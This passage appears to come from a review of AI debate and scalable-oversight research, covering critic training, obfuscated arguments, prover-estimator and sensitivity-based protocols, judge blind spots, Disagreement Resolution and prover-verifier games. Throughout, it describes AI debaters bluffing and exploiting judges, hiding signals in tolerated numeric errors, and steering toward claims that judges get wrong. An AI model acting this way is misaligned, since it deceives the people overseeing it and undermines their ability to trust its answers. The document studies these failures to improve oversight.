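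Stronger critiques helped on questions where the critic could find an input that made a program fail, and hurt on one question where it could not. But even a successful critique could contain an error. In one example, a program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching network. The best critique tested a network with a centre and two branches of one point each. According to the critique, the correct answer was 4, while the program's formula gave 6. The judge's estimated probability that the program was correct fell to zero.

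The correct answer is 5. The first move reaches one of the outer points, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other outer point then takes three more moves on average. The program was wrong on this input, as the critic had said, but the critic's calculation was wrong too. A reward based on the verdict would not penalise that mistake.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary experiments that training against a fixed critic worked no better than training with no critic, so they consider it essential to train both sides together. The two findings may be compatible, because best-of-n treats each question separately, while reinforcement learning can teach the proposer a trick that defeats the same critic on every question. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a stronger critic may matter only once the proposer has begun to exploit the ordinary one. Its debaters did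 not reason before writing and its main judge answered in one word, so the result may not hold in stronger setups.

### Why the two mathematics experiments differ

Debate training made the judge less accurate in the Qwen experiment but protected the judge's accuracy in the Gemini experiment. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the tasks and models. The Qwen policy could already solve most of its problems and recognise most mistakes before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the task artificially harder. The Gemini policy still had a lot to learn about solving its problems and criticising solutions, so both debaters could improve by getting better at mathematics.

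The rules of debate probably mattered too. The 768-token limit in the Qwen experiment allowed a critique of more than 500 words, several times longer than in the Gemini experiment, and in the long Qwen format the critic also spoke twice and went last. The judges also differed. The Gemini judge normally reasoned step by step through both the solution and the critique, and when the researchers prevented it from doing so, the critic began to bluff much as the Qwen critic had. In the Qwen experiment, a stronger judge slowed the decline but did not stop it.

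No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. But the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Critics learned to exploit the judge in the Qwen experiment, in the Gemini experiment without word limits, and to some extent in the Gemini experiment with a weakened judge. The proposer still became more accurate in the Qwen runs and in the Gemini runs with word limits.

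### Tasks without an answer key

Researchers use mathematics problems because an answer key lets them see when the judge is wrong. But the judge can also check the debaters by working through the problem itself. The Gemini judge could solve about two thirds of the problems, so a confident critic often had to argue against the judge's own calculation. A judge assessing a research plan or a policy recommendation has no such calculation to compare with the arguments. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to recognise in those cases.

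A critic of such work can also nearly always find an objection. If a proposer recommends extending a speed limit, the critic can say that the proposal ignored cyclists, delivery costs or the effect on nearby towns. Only some of these omissions would matter, but the critic earns the same reward for any objection that the judge accepts. The proposer might learn to think more carefully, or to add caveats until the judge accepts no objections. Mathematics problems cannot show which it would learn, because a caveat does not change whether the final number is right.

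Mathematics may make the judge's task harder in one respect. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide only whether the final answer was correct. Even when the critic found a real flaw in the reasoning, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was right. An honest critic might help more on a task where one serious flaw is enough to reject the work.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such tasks by training with a small judge and using a more powerful one in place of the answer key. That would detect tricks that work only on the small judge. But in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment on judges that reason before scoring, one policy's trick also fooled a larger judge that was not used in training. If the two judges share a weakness, debate could appear to improve a model's answers when it has only made them more convincing.

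## Debate rules meant to make persuasion matter less

In debate training, Kenton and colleagues used word limits to keep critics from overwhelming the judge. Other researchers have tried to shrink the judge's task instead. Their debaters break an argument into smaller and smaller claims until the judge has to check only one, which should be too simple for rhetoric to matter. The prime-counting example from Irving and colleagues works this way, but only because the opponent can always tell which half of the range has the false count.

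### Errors that neither side can find

Suppose a proposer defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument that works only if every step is correct, and one step is wrong. The critic knows from a separate test that the conclusion is false, but neither the critic nor the proposer can tell which step is wrong, so the critic picks one at random for the judge to check. In 99 cases out of 100 that step is sound, and the proposer wins. The judge has assessed the step correctly but still reaches the wrong verdict. Distrusting all long arguments would not help, because a correct 100-step proof would look the same.

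Prime numbers provide a real example of a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find. The number 8,051 is not prime, because it equals 83 × 97. A dishonest proposer could claim that it is prime because no number from 2 to 89 divides it, and split this into claims about four ranges, 2–22, 23–44, 45–66 and 67–89. Only the last claim is false, and a critic with a calculator can soon find the 83. For a number with hundreds of digits, a fast test can show that it is not prime without revealing a factor, but nobody has published a fast way to find the factors. Both debaters then know that one of the four claims is false, but not which one. If the proposer keeps splitting the chosen range into four, a critic who guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the false claim in all of the first five rounds.

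Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that it emerged naturally in experiments, so debaters may make such arguments without planning to deceive. Training that rewards wins would favour any style of argument in which errors are hard to locate.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

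In the remedy that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The opponent, called the estimator, only says how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The prover, who makes the argument, has to show that these probabilities are wrong. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small reward if it matches the prover's answer.
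2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including the chances of different combinations.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule works out whether the larger claim would then hold. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
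5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. In the last round a person judges a simple claim, and the reward depends on how far the estimator's probability was from that judgement.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains after the first draw. If the estimator calls a claim unlikely but then assigns high probabilities to subclaims that together establish it, the prover gains from the contradiction.

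In the 100-step example, the estimator can say that the conclusion is false, that each step has a 99% chance of being right, and that exactly one is wrong. These statements are consistent. The prover can choose a step and say that 99% is too low. If the step is sound, the prover gains 0.01, and if it is the faulty one, the prover loses 0.99. A prover that can't tell them apart gains nothing on average:

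0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The flaw is now a problem for whoever built the argument. The estimator doesn't have to determine that there is exactly one error. It only has to give probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that it can find them with a limited amount of extra computation. But their bound on that computation grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round. Going from three subclaims to ten multiplies one factor in the bound by about two million.

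The same estimator could also defeat an honest prover with a correct 100-step proof, because the prover would gain only 0.01 for pointing to a sound step. The protocol therefore works only for arguments whose conclusions hold despite small errors, a property that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability and measure with a number ρ. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρ × ε.

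The 100-step argument has ρ = 100, because changing one random step alters each step with only 1% probability but always overturns the conclusion. Suppose instead that a drug counts as effective if most of 99 trials support it, and 66 do. Overturning the conclusion takes errors in at least 17 of those 66 trials, about a quarter, so ρ is about 4.

For arguments with d further levels of subclaims below the first, the main theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. The prover must have a stable argument and know the answer to every subclaim it uses. If the prover is dishonest, the estimator can hold its average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, even when its arguments are unstable or obfuscated. In theory, developers could therefore use the prover's average reward to tell whether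 training had worked, without an answer key.

The difference in average reward between honest and dishonest provers can be small. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 it is 1/256, while the reward in a single final round can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The theorem is about average rewards, so this noise doesn't affect it, but a model in training has to learn from the noisy rewards. An earlier version defined stability in a way that made the theorem's proof fail, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition.

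### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the two roles, prover and estimator, on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions used in earlier debate experiments. Both roles started from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final claim in place of a person. The estimator learned to match their verdicts, with the Brier score as its penalty, and the prover was trained by reinforcement learning.

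Neither the estimator nor the prover improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. The model barely moved from its starting point. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 steps. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims above them, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

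Guan and Hou's experiment does not establish their conclusions that ordinary training cannot learn what the theory's incentives reward and that small models alone do not explain the failure. They had no working estimator or reliable source of subclaims, so they could not isolate the effect of the incentives. The prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned much exploitation, although Guan and Hou write in the abstract that the agents found degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator. The debates were also too shallow to test obfuscated arguments, and Guan and Hou say that the result does not refute the theory. They suggest getting reliable verdicts on the final claims first, then training the estimator alone, and only then training both roles together.

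### Turning away fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that handles the same class of arguments with simpler rules. The proposer breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the critic can show that the conclusion depends too much on small errors, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the remaining claim.

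If the proposer says that 66 of 99 trials support the drug and the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 claims must be lies. A critic who picks one at random therefore finds a lie at least 26% of the time, without knowing anything about the trials. If the proposer claims only 50 supporting trials, a single lie is enough to change the result, and a random pick would find it 2% of the time. The critic can reject that argument as too fragile.

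With the same measure ρ as before, one debate has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of exposing a false answer, where d is now the total number of levels. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and repeating the debate 293 times would raise the chance to 99%. By comparison, if each claim split into 99 subclaims, checking every claim at the bottom level would take 970,299 judgements.

Li and colleagues also give stronger guarantees than those of prover-estimator debate. Their guarantees hold for each question rather than on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy depends on which prover it faces, which makes the strategy harder to learn.

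They also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking for verdicts can do substantially better on the same argument, which is why they call theirs "instance optimal". For the 100-step argument, a procedure that is right 90% of the time needs at least 80 verdicts. Splitting the steps into halves, quarters and so on does not help, because ρ is 2 at each of seven levels, which gives 2⁷ = 128. The protocol avoids obfuscated chains by rejecting them, so honest proposers can't use such chains either. The proof leaves open whether a critic could do better by using its own expertise to find the flaw.

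### Mistakes that a debater can steer towards

Both protocols assume that the person who judges the final claim is right. Even if the judge's mistakes are random and affect only 1% of true claims, an honest proposer who has to survive 293 debates has a 95% chance of losing at least one. Judging each claim several times and taking the majority verdict would mostly solve this, because random mistakes rarely recur on the same claim.

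Systematic mistakes do recur. In a theoretical paper from 2026, which Carro and colleagues summarise, Voudouris and colleagues show that such mistakes could let dishonest debaters win. Suppose a judge always gets the same 1% of simple claims wrong, and a debater can choose among 100 lines of argument that end in different claims. The chance that at least one ends in a claim the judge gets wrong is

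1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A judge who is right about 99% of claims can still be wrong about most of the claims a skilled debater raises, because the debater can choose the ones the judge gets wrong. Picking subclaims at random offers limited protection, since the proposer writes them. Most debate experiments do not measure this danger. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, for example, the researchers assigned the statements that debaters argued for, so the results describe average cases.

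Voudouris and colleagues suggest diverse juries as a possible remedy. If three judges have independent blind spots of 1% each and decide by majority, the debater needs a claim that fools at least two of them, and the chance of finding one falls from 63% to about 3%. If all three share the same blind spot, the chance stays at 63%. The jury experiments fit this prediction, since majority votes among copies of one model preserved the error that most of the copies shared. People with diverse backgrounds may also share weaknesses, such as the sensitivity to rhetoric that Liu and colleagues found in their detective debates.

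### Correct verdicts with slanted evidence

A debater can also influence a judge without causing a wrong verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the prover can show this with accurate evidence. But the prover can choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, a question nobody asked the judge to decide.

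In the earlier example of the drug with ten trials, the missing evidence affected the verdict, so an opponent could supply it. An opponent who argues that the bridge is safe has little reason to dispute the cause of the damage, because the verdict depends on the bridge's safety. Debate therefore gives neither side a reason to correct the impression about maintenance.

Holland and colleagues prove a related result for an older debate protocol. The prover reports a probability at each step of a long computation, and the opponent can challenge any report that is noticeably wrong. Both sides estimate these probabilities from samples, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors, and the prover can use that tolerance to send a hidden signal. Suppose the correct value is 50% at every step, and the prover reports 50.04% if the cause was maintenance and 49.96% if it was something else. Neither report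 is far enough off to lose a challenge. A reader who knows what to look for could correctly tell whether the cause was maintenance 58% of the time after 62,500 steps, barely better than guessing, and 98% of the time after 6.25 million steps.

This shows that a transcript can serve another purpose even when its reports are accurate and the verdict is correct. It does not show that slanted evidence changes what people believe, because the theorem measures how much information a transcript contains, whether or not a reader notices it. A tiny numerical signal is also very different from a selection of evidence about a bridge.

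As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over a run of recent reports. With 100 reports, this can detect a steady shift about ten times smaller than checking single reports can, but the verifier has to do more work. Shifts that cancel out within the run would still go undetected. There is also no obvious way to apply the check to prose, because there is no agreed number to compare a choice of evidence against.

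### Letting the models change sides

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops the contest between models, whereas the designs described so far only change its rules. Two models that have given different answers read each other's reasoning, list the specific points on which they conflict, and state which of them has the stronger case on each. They look for the crux, the disputed premise or step that the disagreement depends on. Each model may then keep its answer or adopt the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge makes the final decision.

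The researchers used difficult multiple-choice questions from three tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, and kept only those that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. The table shows how often the final answer was correct, averaged over the three tests and two judges (GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B).

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
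| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who do not interact | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution's 13-point lead over debate partly reflects how badly debate did. Judges were more accurate when they read two separate cases than when the models argued with each other. Disagreement Resolution beat the separate cases by only 5 points overall, and did worse than them with GPT-4o and Claude. Always accepting the stronger model's first answer would have been slightly better overall than Disagreement Resolution, but a developer would have to know which model was stronger. The lead over debate does not depend on one model being stronger, however. When the researchers chose questions so that each model started out right about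 half the time, Disagreement Resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons.

The judge contributed very little. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. The judge's accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often the models agreed on the right answer. When they agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", the judge rarely rejected it. The procedure excludes questions on which both models start with the same wrong answer. The method helped most with the weakest judges; with stronger judges, debate did about 3 points better.

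Because the judge is so passive, persuasion matters mainly between the two models. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 126 graduate-level science questions. At each turn, one model wrote several messages, and the other chose the one it found most persuasive, regardless of whether it was true. With a single message per turn, the final answer was right on 85 questions. When GPT-4o wrote the messages, there were 90 correct answers with two messages to choose from and 89 with four. When Claude wrote them, there were 87 and 84. Selecting for persuasiveness thus made little difference, but choosing the best of four messages is weak pressure compared with training, and both models were still instructed to look for the truth.

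Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow those instructions. They say that debate and Disagreement Resolution are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but their data suggest that Disagreement Resolution could be more so. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its recorded decisions, including many in which it had been right. A dishonest partner could therefore often have won by never changing its answer. In debate, the opponent at least has a reason to keep objecting. Jiang and colleagues also did not use Disagreement Resolution for training. Rewarding agreement would again reward a model for convincing someone, in this case the other model.

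### Training answers that a weak checker can follow

Prover-verifier games change the answers rather than the discussion about them. In the version that Kirchner and colleagues tested in 2024, a small verifier learns from an answer key to tell a "helpful" prover's correct solutions from a "sneaky" prover's incorrect ones. The provers then train to get their solutions accepted, the verifier trains on those new solutions, including the ones that fooled it, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle makes the verifier harder to fool, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that are easy to recognize as correct.

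Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model only for correct final answers to school mathematics problems could make its solutions harder to check. Training with the verifier avoided this. The helpful prover improved during training but ended up less accurate than a model trained for correct answers alone. Researchers have called this loss a "legibility tax".

A developer might accept the tax where people have to rely on answers they can't fully verify. But the method uses an answer key both to train the verifier and to decide which solutions to reward. On tasks without an answer key, developers would have to hope that clear writing learned on mathematics carries over.

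### What each design asks of the judge and the debaters

The designs differ mainly in who has to do more work. Those that make the judge's task smaller generally require more of the debaters or set stricter requirements for the arguments they may use.

| Design | Task for the judge | Task for the models |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with one short critique | Weigh a whole answer against an attack on it | Find a flaw and explain it briefly |
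| Prover-estimator debate | Decide one simple claim correctly | Prover: build a stable argument and know whether each part is true. Estimator: give probabilities that the prover can't improve on |
| Debate that excludes fragile arguments | Decide one simple claim per debate, over many debates | Proposer: build a stable argument and know whether each part is true. Critic: calculate how much the conclusion depends on each part |
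| Disagreement Resolution | Confirm the answer the models agree on, or choose between two | Look for the truth and give way when wrong |
| Prover-verifier game | Check one solution written to be easy to follow | Write correct solutions that a small model can verify |

Excluding fragile arguments may do little harm in mathematics, because a computer proof checker can verify a long series of steps without a human judge. It does more harm in law or public policy, where a sound argument can depend on every step and no program can check the steps. In these fields, a developer could ask the proposer for several independent lines of evidence, which would make the argument more stable, but some true conclusions have only one line of evidence.
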